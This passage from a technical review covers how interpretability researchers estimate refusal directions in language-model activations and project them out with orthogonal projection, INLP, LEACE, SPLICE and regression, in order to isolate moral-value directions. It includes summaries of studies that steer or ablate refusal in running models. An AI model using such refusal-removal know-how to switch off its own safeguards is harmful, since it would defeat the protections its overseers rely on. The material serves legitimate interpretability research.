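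Commenting on the researchers' write-up, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that "No" answers the question and is not a refusal. The researchers accepted that their refusal direction may produce refusal-like words without any decision to decline. If so, the direction would push the reply towards "No" regardless of the model's harm judgement. The test still shows that the two directions have different effects, but it is weak evidence that the harm judgement stayed the same.

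Reblitz-Richardson tried to repeat the test and got mixed results. The harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it flipped 23% at first, but none in a stricter run that matched its strength to that of a random direction. The clusters and cosines are therefore stronger evidence for separate directions than these interventions are.

Harm is usually part of what a study of moral judgement measures, so a refusal direction computed from the harmful-versus-harmless contrast is a particularly bad one to subtract.

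### Contrasts that hold more constant

*ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) computes its refusal vector from harmful prompts only. The vector is the average activation on prompts the model refuses minus the average on prompts it answers, both taken at the final token of the chat template. Because every prompt is harmful, much of the harm signal should cancel.

Some of the harm component will probably remain, because the harmful requests a model answers are likely to be milder or vaguer than those it refuses, or to come from particular categories. Suppose the refused requests are more harmful than the answered ones by a quarter of the gap between ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. In the earlier example, the estimate becomes (1, 3) and its cosine with refusal rises from 0.6 to 0.95, but harm still makes up 10% of its squared length. The design also needs enough harmful requests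 that the model answers, and a well-trained model may answer few.

In *ALTSTEER*, a signal based on the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless requests more consistently across datasets than a signal based on harmfulness did. This comparison doesn't test the harmful-only contrast, because Kwon and colleagues built both of its signals from harmful and harmless reference prompts.

An analyst can also estimate the nuisance using only harmless requests. Maskey and colleagues took the average activation for harmless requests that a model wrongly refused and subtracted the average for those it answered. The refused requests tended to contain alarming text, such as a violent sentence to translate, so the difference reflects alarming content rather than harmful intent.

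Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, go further by keeping the whole request the same. They paired each of 200 harmless questions with a refusing reply and an agreeing reply, then compared the activations at the end of each reply. This removes the request from the difference, though the reply's wording and tone can still affect it. Another model was instructed to write the replies, so the contrast may capture the presence of a refusal in the text rather than the process by which a model decides to refuse.

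| Contrast | What it holds constant | What else it may pick up |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful minus answered harmless | Very little | Harm, topic, dataset style |
| Refused harmful minus answered harmful | Most harmful content | Severity, clarity and category of harm |
| Refused harmless minus answered harmless | Absence of harmful intent | Alarming words, type of task |
| Refusing minus agreeing reply to the same request | The entire request | Wording and tone of the reply |

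The second contrast is best for searching for moral content, if the analyst also matches the two groups on severity and topic. The last contrast suits studies of finished replies, where apologetic wording is the nuisance.

### Using neutral text

The second source of estimates needs no labels for the nuisance. The analyst collects text in which the target is absent, finds the directions along which its activations vary most, and treats these as nuisance. The text plays the role of what statisticians call a negative control. Sofroniew and colleagues cleaned their emotion vectors in this way:

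1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotions, 205,200 in all, without naming the emotion.
2. The researchers recorded the model's activations on every story and averaged them from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the mean across all emotions.
4. They ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts and kept the leading principal components that together explained 50% of the variance.
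5. They projected these components out of each emotion vector.

The third step removes what all the stories share, and since the stories for every emotion cover the same 100 topics, it also cancels much of the effect of topic. The last two steps deal with the remaining overlap between an emotion vector and the directions in which ordinary text varies. Even a slight overlap can matter. If the emotion itself changes the emotion score by 1 unit and activations vary by 20 units along a formatting direction, a cosine of 0.1 between that direction and the emotion vector adds fluctuations of 2 units to the score.

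Sofroniew and colleagues cleaned the vectors and left the activations alone, but for computing scores the two are equivalent. If p₁, …, p_K are the neutral components, the cleaned vector is

v′ = v − (v·p₁)p₁ − … − (v·p_K)p_K

and v′·h equals v·h′, where h′ is the activation h after the same subtraction. They report that the cleanup reduced token-to-token fluctuations in the scores, and that their qualitative findings also held with the raw vectors. The cleanup was therefore a modest refinement, and none of their main conclusions depended on it.

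In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, a model not trained as an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues had not released their neutral transcripts, so Hollowell generated 500 new dialogues with their published prompt. The prompt specifies exchanges between a person and an AI assistant about code, facts and practical tasks, with no feelings or pleasantries. Projecting out the neutral components removed 18% of the variance in the raw emotion vectors.

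Hollowell then compared the principal components of the emotion vectors with human ratings of 45 emotions. The first component should correlate with valence (how pleasant an emotion is), and the second with arousal (how agitated or calm it is). The table gives the correlations for layer 31, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and for the token embeddings, the initial vectors before any layer has run.

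| | Valence, raw | Valence, cleaned | Arousal, raw | Arousal, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 0.378 | 0.479 | 0.282 | 0.179 |
| Layer 31 | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.619 | 0.668 |

At layer 31, cleaning brought both axes slightly closer to the human ratings. The estimates are rough because they rest on only 45 emotions, and the raw values fall well within the 95% intervals for the cleaned correlations (0.54–0.85 and 0.48–0.80). At the embeddings, cleaning raised the valence correlation by 0.10 and lowered the arousal correlation by 0.10. The arousal signal may not have been lost, since arousal often aligns with the first or third component in Gemma's early layers. Still, cleaning can evidently help one target and obscure another.

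It also left a good deal of nuisance behind. Hollowell searched 47,274 documents for the token on which each cleaned vector scored highest. For 90 of the 171 emotions, that token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Many of the numbers came from tags that replaced people's names in a set of anonymised conversations. Random directions peaked on such tokens 66% of the time, compared with about 52% for the emotion vectors. The passages around the emotion vectors' peaks were usually emotional, so the vectors are better at finding emotional passages than at locating the emotion within them.

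In a second replication, the arousal results depended heavily on which model wrote the stories. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, applied the 50% rule to two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using only 40 neutral stories. Valence correlations peaked at 0.76 and 0.83. Arousal correlations did not exceed about 0.2 for either model on stories written by Apertus, but passed 0.4 for both on stories written by Gemma. The neutral stories came from the same model as the emotional ones, so changing the writer may have changed the estimated nuisance as well as the emotion vectors. Also, 40 texts can provide at most 39 dimensions of variation, even if the nuisance has more.

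This method would probably miss refusal altogether. The prompt for the neutral dialogues specifies that the assistant gives a helpful response, so refusal hardly varies in them, and PCA finds only what varies. Adding a few refusals might not be enough, given how little of the variance lies along the refusal direction in OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS. The analyst would need text in which refusal varies a lot while the moral content stays constant. Requests that a model declines because they lack a necessary detail or because it can't carry them out seem to fit. They would be a good control if the model refused them the same way it refuses harmful requests.

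### One direction or several

Refusals for different reasons do not share a single direction. The 11 refusal directions that Joad and colleagues studied had typical cosines of 0.4–0.6. At a cosine of 0.5, projecting out one direction removes only a quarter of another's squared length. The directions formed two broad groups, one for refusals on grounds of safety or policy and one for refusals of requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. When the researchers removed the safety-derived direction from the running model, it still declined roughly 30–50% of the requests in the second group.

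The cosines are approximate. Joad and colleagues estimated each direction from 32 prompts per group, and noise in samples that small makes directions look less alike than they are. But they used the same pool of harmless prompts as the comparison for most of the directions, which makes them look more alike.

Zhao and colleagues report that refusal directions are fairly consistent across categories of risk, while harm directions vary more. This is compatible with the findings of Joad and colleagues, who included harmless requests as well as the harmful kinds that Zhao and colleagues compared. In Llama-3.1-8B, Maskey and colleagues found a cosine of 0.41 at layer 17 between the standard refusal direction, averaged over correct refusals, and the average direction for mistaken refusals. Projecting out the standard direction would therefore remove about 17% of the squared length of the average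 direction for mistaken refusals. They also found that the direction for mistaken refusals changed with the task.

The obvious response is to remove more dimensions. Suppose there are 11 refusal directions and every pair has a cosine of 0.5. The component they share accounts for 6/11, or 55%, of their combined squared length, and each of the other ten dimensions accounts for 4.5%. Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they broke activations down into finer features. Many kinds of refusal share a core of features, while a long tail of other features is specific to particular kinds.

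Suppose also that the activations fill 15 equally important dimensions, close to the effective number at OLMo-3's decision token. If k of them are removed, a target unrelated to refusal loses k/15 of its squared length on average.

| Dimensions removed | Refusal left, averaged over the 11 kinds | Unrelated target lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 7% |
| 3 | 36% | 20% |
| 5 | 27% | 33% |
| 11 | 0% | 73% |

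Each dimension removed after the first takes out 4.5 percentage points of refusal and 6.7 points of the target. On the tokens of the request, where OLMo-3's activations have more than 40 effective dimensions, the loss would be at most 2.5 points per dimension. The number of dimensions that can reasonably be removed therefore depends on the token position.

Wang and colleagues measured this trade-off by intervening on models as they ran. They define the steering dimensionality of refusal as the smallest number of dimensions that gives reliable control over it, beyond which adding more helps little. They tried one, two, three and five dimensions on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. One dimension was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, but even five were not enough for refusals in general, such as when a model declines a harmless question because its instructions tell it to decline everything.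 The dimensions found from harmful requests also had little effect on these general refusals.

In Qwen2.5-3B, removing three or five dimensions started to make the model's text incoherent, so the removed subspace must have contained something the model needed for ordinary writing. An analyst working on stored activations would not see this incoherence, although the same information would be missing from the data. The Overcorrection section covers the separate problem of losing the target itself.

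The number of dimensions also means different things under different methods. If every refused prompt differs from its answered partner by the same vector plus noise, that vector is the average difference, and PCA discards it when centring the differences. Singular value decomposition finds leading directions without centring, and k-means with one cluster returns the average. Wang and colleagues found that all three methods captured refusal of harmful requests in Qwen, but only singular value decomposition and k-means were effective in Llama, perhaps for this reason. An analyst using PCA on paired differences should therefore add the average difference to the subspace separately.

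Choosing the number of dimensions by a share of variance can fail, as it did when Reblitz-Richardson applied it to the differences in OLMo-3's activations between paired moral and neutral texts, pooled across datasets. The sizes of the successive components (31, 18, 15 and 14) levelled off without a clear break, and explaining 90% of the variance took 385 of the model's 4,096 dimensions.

The resulting subspace did not distinguish refusal or persona directions from random ones, since all of them had 0.7–0.8 of their length inside it. A direction chosen uniformly at random would have only √(385/4,096), or about 0.31, of its length inside, so the random directions in this test were presumably covariance-matched, as they are elsewhere in the study. Subtracting this subspace as a nuisance would remove 49–64% of the squared length of each of these directions, whether or not the direction was related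 to morality.

The rule failed because each pair of texts differs in many ways besides its moral content, and a variance threshold counts all of them. Reblitz-Richardson's three-dimensional moral subspace avoids this problem because each of its directions is an average over a whole dataset, which cancels most of the differences peculiar to single pairs. An analyst could estimate refusal the same way, with one averaged direction for each kind of refusal in the data. If the data contain only refusals of harmful requests, that may well be a single direction.

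## Projecting the nuisance out: orthogonal, least-squares and task-preserving projections

Once an analyst has an estimated refusal direction, the next question is how much of it to subtract from each activation. The dot product is the obvious measure, but newer methods use others, and the choice can change the target direction that the analyst then finds. When there is one vector n to remove, most of the methods have the same form:

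h′ = h − (w·h)n, where w·n = 1

Here h is an activation minus the dataset's average. Each method uses a readout vector w and subtracts (w·h)n from h. The condition w·n = 1 ensures that the subtraction maps n to zero. The methods differ in their choice of w.

### One example for all the methods

Suppose activations have two coordinates. The first is 3 if the model refuses a request and −3 if it answers. The second is 2 if the request is morally wrong and −2 if it isn't. The true refusal direction is then (1, 0), and the true target direction, moral wrongness, is (0, 1). In a dataset of eight prompts, the two coordinates have the same sign in six.

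| | Morally wrong | Not wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | (3, 2), three prompts | (3, −2), one prompt |
| Answered | (−3, 2), one prompt | (−3, −2), three prompts |

The refused prompts average (3, 1) and the answered ones average (−3, −1), so the difference in means points along n = (3, 1). n has a positive component along the target direction because most of the refused prompts are morally wrong. The morally wrong prompts average (1.5, 2), which has a cosine of 0.8 with the true target direction, so a useful removal method should produce a direction with a cosine above 0.8.

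### Orthogonal projection

An orthogonal projection uses a scaled copy of n as the readout, w = n/(n·n). Here n = (3, 1), so w = (0.3, 0.1). For the activation h = (3, 2), w·h = 1.1, and subtracting 1.1n from h leaves (−0.3, 0.9).

To remove several directions at once, the analyst makes them the columns of a matrix R and computes

h′ = (I − RRᵀ)h

where I is the identity matrix. The columns must have length 1 and be at right angles to one another. Refusal directions don't meet this condition as they stand, since those for different kinds of refusal overlap. If r₁ and r₂ have a cosine of 0.5, subtracting both components from the vector r₁ leaves −0.5r₂, so some refusal comes back with its sign reversed. The analyst should first replace the directions with perpendicular ones that span the same subspace.

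After the projection in the example, the refused and the answered prompts both have an average activation of zero. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that equal group averages are necessary and sufficient for linear concept erasure, meaning that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average activation, so groups with equal average activations get equal average scores. For the usual (convex) measures of error, a constant score then does at least as well as the classifier.

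Orthogonal projection along the difference in means is therefore enough to erase a two-way label such as refusal. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) call this mean projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) extends it to several groups. The guarantee holds only for the prompts used to compute n. Projecting out a refusal direction computed from the usual harmful and harmless datasets may leave the averages unequal on a set of moral dilemmas.

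### Why iterative nullspace projection removes too much

An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works with classifiers instead of averages. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced it in *Null It Out* (2020):

1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the nuisance.
2. Project its weight vector out of the activations.
3. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than chance.

In the example, a least-squares classifier for refusal has weights along (1, 0), the true refusal direction. Projecting out this direction leaves the morally wrong prompts at (0, 2) and the others at (0, −2), which is the ideal result. But three of the four refused prompts are at (0, 2) and three of the four answered ones are at (0, −2), so a second classifier still predicts refusal with 75% accuracy. INLP then removes (0, 1) as well, which leaves every prompt at (0, 0).

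A classifier's weight vector generally differs from the vector between the group averages, so removing the weight vector's direction doesn't make the averages equal. In the example, one projection along (3, 1) would have met INLP's stopping rule and kept a dimension. Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared the two approaches on gender in word embeddings. A single mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer words' nearest neighbours. INLP scored better on one test of biased word associations, but most of its effects appeared after it had already hidden gender from linear classifiers. *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes another drawback, that every round of INLP shortens the vectors, eventually to zero.

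### LEACE: the smallest change that works

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, guarantees erasure with the smallest average squared change to the activations:

1. Whiten the activations, which means transforming them so that they vary equally in every direction.
2. In the whitened space, project out the directions that covary with the nuisance label.
3. Undo the whitening.

As a formula,

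h′ = h − W⁺PWh

where W is the whitening matrix, W⁺ is its pseudoinverse and P is the orthogonal projection onto the directions that step 2 removes. With one nuisance vector, this is the general form with the readout w = Σ⁻¹n/(n·Σ⁻¹n), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Σ⁻¹n also gives the weights of a least-squares probe for the nuisance. LEACE therefore measures refusal with a probe and subtracts it along the difference in means.

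In the example, Σ has rows (9, 3) and (3, 4), which gives w = (1/3, 0). This readout gives no weight to the second coordinate, which correlates with refusal only because moral wrongness does. LEACE subtracts (3, 1) from every refused prompt and adds it to every answered prompt. The four kinds of prompt end up at (0, 1), (0, −3), (0, 3) and (0, −1), all on the true target axis. LEACE recovers the exact axis because the example has no noise and refusal is perfectly readable.

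Erasure determines only which directions must become zero, so LEACE can choose the subspace the results lie in, and its projection is usually oblique. Earlier work had assumed that the projection should be orthogonal, because an orthogonal projection moves a point to the nearest point in a given subspace.

Using LEACE instead of INLP can change a scientific conclusion. Belrose and colleagues repeated an experiment that removed part-of-speech information from single layers of BERT, an early language model from Google, to see how much the model relied on it. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information readable, whereas LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. The INLP result probably reflects the hundreds of other dimensions it deleted, so it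 is weak evidence of where BERT uses parts of speech.

### SPLICE: keeping the target's covariance

LEACE takes no account of what the analyst is looking for. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a constraint for this. Their method is called SPLICE, or SPLINCE in later papers. It looks for the projection matrix A that changes the activations least while satisfying

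AΣ_hz = 0 and AΣ_hy = Σ_hy

where Σ_hz is the covariance of the activations with the nuisance label and Σ_hy is their covariance with the target label. The solution is

A = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW

The columns of U span all directions orthogonal to the whitened nuisance covariance. The columns of V span the whitened target covariance and all directions orthogonal to both whitened covariances.

For a single nuisance and a single target, SPLICE again has the general form, but its readout w must also give zero on the covariance between the activations and the target, which is (1.5, 2) in the example. The conditions w·(3, 1) = 1 and w·(1.5, 2) = 0 give w = (4/9, −1/3). The resulting projection takes (3, 2) to (1, 1.33) and (−3, 2) to (3, 4).

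The table compares the methods on the example. Under every method, the result for a prompt that isn't morally wrong is the negative of the result for its opposite point, so the result for (−3, −2) is the negative of the result for (3, 2).

| Method | Refused and wrong | Answered and wrong | Average of all wrong prompts | Cosine of this average with the true target | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
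| None | (3, 2) | (−3, 2) | (1.5, 2) | 0.80 | 0 |
| Orthogonal | (−0.3, 0.9) | (−0.9, 2.7) | (−0.45, 1.35) | 0.95 | 10.3 |
| INLP | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | undefined | 13 |
| LEACE | (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (0, 1.5) | 1.00 | 10 |
| SPLICE | (1, 1.33) | (3, 4) | (1.5, 2) | 0.80 | 13.3 |

SPLICE does not move the average of the morally wrong prompts, so that average's cosine with the true target stays at 0.8. SPLICE is constrained to preserve the covariance with the target, which for a two-way label is proportional to the difference in means. It therefore also preserves the difference in means, including any refusal mixed into it, and does not help an analyst who uses that difference to find value directions. SPLICE is meant to keep a known task working after an unwanted concept is removed.

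SPLICE has no solution when the whitened nuisance and target covariances span subspaces that share any direction, because it would have to map the same vector to zero and also leave it unchanged. With one nuisance label and one target label, this happens when the two covariances are parallel. SPLICE would therefore have no solution for an evaluation that counts every refusal as the fair response, such as the one in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, because its nuisance and target labels are the same.

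Near this limit, a solution exists but distorts the activations badly. If the two labels in the example agreed on 95% of prompts instead of 75%, the mean squared change would be 64 for SPLICE and 12 for LEACE, compared with a total activation variance of 13.

### How SPLICE performs

Holstege and colleagues expected SPLICE to help most when the nuisance and the task are strongly correlated. They tested this on Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies, by removing gender from BERT's last layer and classifying people as professors or not. They varied how often "male" coincided with "professor" (and "female" with "not professor") in the training data, and tested on data where gender and profession were uncorrelated. In a second experiment, they classified online comments in English, German and French as toxic or not after removing information about which language each comment was in.

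In both experiments, SPLICE increasingly outperformed SAL and LEACE as the correlation rose, both in overall accuracy and in accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and concept. When gender and profession matched in 90% of the biographies, LEACE kept 7% of the squared length of the target's covariance and SAL kept 0.1%, while SPLICE keeps all of it by design. On the full dataset of 28 professions, where the link with gender is weaker, the three methods were statistically indistinguishable after refitting the classifier.

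The researchers also edited the last layer of three Llama models without refitting anything. Each prompt opened a sentence about someone in a given job, and they measured the odds that the model would continue with "he" rather than "she". Every job had a stereotype score (high for "plumber") and a factual score (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). They wanted to remove the effect of the stereotype and keep the effect of the facts. The table shows the factor by which a one-unit rise in the factual score multiplied the odds of "he".

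| Model | No removal | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.20 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

All three methods reduced the corresponding stereotype figure from between 3.6 and 4.0 to between 0.79 and 0.88, where 1 means no effect. SPLICE retained the most factual influence in every model, but in both Llama 2 models it raised this influence well above its original level. This may be because SPLICE preserves the target's covariance only on data with the original correlation. If the projection from the eight-prompt example is applied to equal numbers of all four kinds of prompt, the morally wrong ones average (2, 2.67), a third longer than the (1.5, 2) it was designed to preserve. The test data for the Llama models were also chosen so that the two scores were uncorrelated.

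SPLICE was less reliable when Holstege and colleagues edited earlier layers as well. On WinoBias, a test of whether a model links a pronoun to the right profession, accuracy in Llama 2 7B fell as they applied SPLICE to more layers. They suggest this may be because SPLICE had to preserve covariances with 40 profession labels at once. On the "he" or "she" task, the factual figure for the same model was 37.94 when they edited the last three layers, 15.09 for the last five and 78.17 for the last nine. They acknowledge that SPLICE prioritizes preserving the covariance over limiting distortion.

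In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) reduce the overlap between the target and the nuisance before erasing anything. They measure interference as the share of the target's decodability that is lost when LEACE removes the nuisance, and they train a transformation of the activations to reduce it. Applying this transformation before existing erasure methods raised accuracy in the worst-served group by an average of 21.89 points and left similar amounts of the unwanted concept behind. The interference score would be a useful warning before removing refusal. The transformation is less suitable for interpretability, because a direction found in the transformed activations may not be one the model uses.

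### When the choice of projection makes no difference

Orthogonal projection, LEACE and SPLICE give the four kinds of prompt in the example different coordinates but the same relative positions. Each method maps the prompts to multiples of a single vector: 1 for refused and wrong, −3 for refused and not wrong, 3 for answered and wrong, and −1 for answered and not wrong. That vector is (−0.3, 0.9) for orthogonal projection, (0, 1) for LEACE and (1, 1.33) for SPLICE. A new classifier can compensate for the different vector by changing its weights.

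Holstege and colleagues prove this in general. The kernel of a projection is the set of vectors it maps to zero. If two projections have the same kernel, an invertible linear map connects their outputs, so a linear model fitted without regularisation makes identical predictions from either, provided the loss has a unique minimum. When the researchers reduced the regularisation penalty on Bias in Bios, the differences between the methods shrank to nothing, as the theorem implies.

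The theorem doesn't apply to difference in means, which has no weights to adjust, or to the later layers of a frozen model. It is also of limited use for most probes of language models, which need a penalty because activations have thousands of coordinates and datasets often have only hundreds of prompts. The penalty favours directions with large variance, and those variances depend on which projection is used.

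### Removing refusal within each moral class

After LEACE, the morally wrong prompts in the example are at (0, 1) if the model refused them and at (0, 3) if it answered, so anyone who knows the moral label can still tell whether the model refused. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when the nuisance and target labels are associated, removing the nuisance both overall and within each target class makes the target linearly unreadable too. Suppose that refused and answered prompts had the same average within each moral class. The refused group contains a higher proportion of morally wrong prompts, so its overall average would be closer to theirs. The two groups' overall averages could be equal only if the moral classes also had the same average, and then the moral label would no longer be linearly readable.

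He and colleagues therefore propose a variant, task-conditional LEACE, which equalises the averages within each class but lets the overall averages differ. Among the morally wrong prompts in the example, refused and answered activations differ by (6, 0), so this method removes the true refusal direction, (1, 0). It moves every morally wrong prompt to (1.5, 2) and every other prompt to (−1.5, −2), so the activations now predict refusal only as well as the moral label does.

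Task-conditional LEACE again leaves the average of the morally wrong prompts unchanged, so it doesn't remove refusal from a difference in means either. An analyst could instead estimate the refusal direction within each moral class and project it out orthogonally. In the example, this gives (0, 2) and (0, −2), which lie exactly along the target direction.

The researchers tested their variant on 19,237 chest X-rays. The target was a collapsed lung, and the nuisance was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. They scored classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). A linear classifier for collapsed lungs scored 0.907 on the original data, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after the variant. Classifiers given the diagnosis detected the tube about equally well after LEACE (0.771) and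 the variant (0.767), compared with 0.870 on the original data. These included nonlinear classifiers, which neither method guards against.

On 85 pairs of facial attributes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the variant helped only where the two attributes were strongly associated. Its average benefit across all pairs was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The variant also needs enough examples of every combination of the two attributes. Only about 100 suitable X-rays showed a tube without a collapsed lung, too few to estimate a direction well in 768 dimensions. For refusal, the scarce combinations would be harmless requests that the model refuses and morally wrong ones that it answers.

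### Where in the analysis to remove it

An analyst can remove the nuisance from a direction already found, from stored activations before fitting anything, or from a model's activations as it runs.

With difference in means, the first two options are equivalent, because the average of projected activations is the projection of their average. Projecting n out of (1.5, 2) gives (−0.45, 1.35), the same as in the table. With PCA the order matters, since removing a strong nuisance from the data can change which components rank highest. A probe's weights may already correct for the nuisance. In the example, a least-squares probe for moral wrongness fitted to the raw activations has weights along (0, 1), and projecting (3, 1) out of them reduces their cosine with the true target from 1 to 0.95.

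Cleaning a direction after finding it often changes little, as with the emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues. *From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) gives a more mixed example. Xu found a direction for explaining things by analogy, using the difference in means between requests for analogies and requests for technical explanations. Adding the direction to a model's activations produced more analogies, but at high strength the model began repeating the word "imagine". Projecting out the output directions of "imagine" and some related words shortened the vector by only 1–5%.

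At strengths of 0.5 to 1, the original and cleaned vectors worked equally well. At a strength of 2, the original vector made Gemma 2 9B write "imagine" 37–40 times in a response and reduced its quality score from 3.0 to 1.4 out of 5. The cleaned vector cut the repetitions to 3–6. At strengths of 3 and above, even the cleaned vector could make a model repeat other words. An orthogonal projection that shortens a vector by 1–5% turns it by 8–18 degrees, so a small change in length can understate the change in direction.

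Intervening in a running model tests whether its later computations depend on the information. Belrose and colleagues did this with concept scrubbing, removing part-of-speech information at every layer. Because each edit changes the next layer's input, they fitted LEACE one layer at a time, using activations already edited at the earlier layers. They measured the damage by the model's prediction loss in bits per byte of text. For LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, while removing random subspaces of the same size had no effect.

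An experiment with SAL alone would have greatly overstated how much the model depends on parts of speech. Even LEACE can do substantial unintended damage at this scale. It raised the loss of Pythia 12B, another open model, from 0.62 to 3.20 bits, which is worse than the 2.66 bits of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Losing grammatical categories alone should not make a model worse than one that ignores context, so some of the damage probably came from feeding the layers activations unlike those in training. Analysts who only want to find a value direction can avoid this problem by working on stored activations.

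### Removing a direction or regressing out a score

Genomic corrections usually start from the samples. The analyst gives each sample a nuisance value, such as its batch, regresses every gene on that value and keeps the residuals. The equivalent for activations is to regress every coordinate on the refusal label. With z = 1 for refusals, z = −1 for answers and equal numbers of both,

h′ = h − z·n

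where n is half the difference in means. Belrose and colleagues derive the same correction as the "oracle" version of LEACE, which has access to the true label of every activation. The link is easy to check. The smallest change that makes a coordinate uncorrelated with z is to subtract the part that z predicts linearly, and what remains is by definition the regression residual.

Ordinary LEACE has to estimate the label z from the activation. It replaces z with ẑ/R², where ẑ is the least-squares prediction of z and R² is the share of z's variance that ẑ explains. If R² is 0.5, LEACE's mean squared change is twice that of the oracle version. If R² is 1, as in the eight-prompt example, the two versions are identical.

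They are also usually identical on the fitting data when there are more coordinates than prompts, because a least-squares probe can then reproduce any labels perfectly. With 800 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, LEACE subtracts the label's effect from those 800 prompts, but its readout may be badly overfitted when applied to new prompts.

Regressing out the label requires a label for every activation, including those in the test data, which is one source of leakage. When He and colleagues tried it on the X-rays, a nonlinear classifier given the diagnosis detected the chest tube with an AUROC 0.066 to 0.142 higher than in the original data. The overall difference between images with and without a tube includes much of the difference between diagnoses, so subtracting all of it from images that share a diagnosis overcorrects and leaves a new trace of the tube.

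When no labels exist, genomic analysts regress out a score computed from the data. Let X be the matrix of centred activations, with a row for every prompt, and let s = Xr be the prompts' scores on a direction r. Projecting out the direction works on the columns of X, and regressing out the score works on its rows:

projecting out the direction: X′ = X(I − rrᵀ)

regressing out the score: X′ = (I − ssᵀ/(s·s))X

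The regression maps an activation h to h′ = h − (r·h)Σr/(r·Σr). It subtracts a multiple of Σr, the vector of each coordinate's covariance with the score, whereas the projection subtracts a multiple of r. The two agree only if r is a principal component, meaning that Σr is a multiple of r. The regression is the same as LEACE with the score in place of the nuisance label.

In the example, the true refusal direction is r = (1, 0). Projecting it out deletes the first coordinate and leaves every morally wrong prompt at (0, 2). The score is the first coordinate, and its covariances with the two coordinates are 9 and 3, so the regression also subtracts a third of the first coordinate from the second. This puts morally wrong prompts at (0, 1) if refused and (0, 3) if answered, the same as after LEACE. The regression therefore removes the moral signal's correlation with refusal along with part of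 the signal itself, while the projection keeps both.

Geneticists who use principal components of their own data don't have to choose between orthogonal and least-squares projection. Analysts of activations usually do. Refusal directions come from labelled contrasts and neutral components come from other texts, so neither is likely to be a principal component of the activations under study.

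## Modelling the nuisance together with the target

The methods in the previous section estimate refusal, subtract it, and then look for the target. Statisticians who work with gene data often estimate both signals together in one regression. This is straightforward if the nuisance was recorded for every sample. Otherwise, the analyst needs a further assumption to tell the nuisance from the target, and the assumptions geneticists use suit activations poorly.

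### One regression for both signals

The model is

Y = Xβ + Wα + E

Y is the matrix of centred activations, with one row per prompt and one column per coordinate. The columns X and W contain each prompt's target and nuisance labels, respectively, and E is noise. The vectors β and α describe how activations change with the target and nuisance labels, respectively, so β points in the target direction and α in the nuisance direction.

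If the analyst knows both X and W, least squares gives an estimate of β. Gerard and Stephens (2017), in *Unifying and Generalizing Methods for Removing Unwanted Variation Based on Negative Controls*, write it as

β̂ = (XᵀSX)⁻¹XᵀSY, where S = I − W(WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ

Multiplying a column by S subtracts the part of it that W predicts linearly, which is called partialling out W. S is symmetric, and applying it twice is the same as applying it once, so XᵀSX = (SX)ᵀ(SX) and XᵀSY = (SX)ᵀ(SY). The formula is therefore an ordinary regression of SY on SX, so partialling W out of both the activations and the target label before regressing gives the same β̂ as the joint fit.

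Cleaning only the activations gives (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀSY. With one target label and one nuisance label, this equals the joint estimate multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two labels. The estimate is too small because the activations no longer contain anything that refusal predicts, but the target label still does.

The eight-prompt example from the previous section shows the difference. Its two labels have a correlation of 0.5. When each label is coded as 1 or −1, the true effects are β = (0, 2) for moral wrongness and α = (3, 0) for refusal.

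| Method | Estimated effect of moral wrongness |
|---|---|
| Regress activations on the moral label alone | (1.5, 2) |
| Partial refusal out of the activations only | (0, 1.5) |
| Partial refusal out of both | (0, 2) |
| Joint fit | (0, 2) |

Partialling refusal out of the moral label leaves values of ±1.5 for the two prompts on which the labels disagree and ±0.5 for the other six. The joint fit therefore weights most heavily the morally wrong prompt that the model answered and the harmless prompt that it refused.

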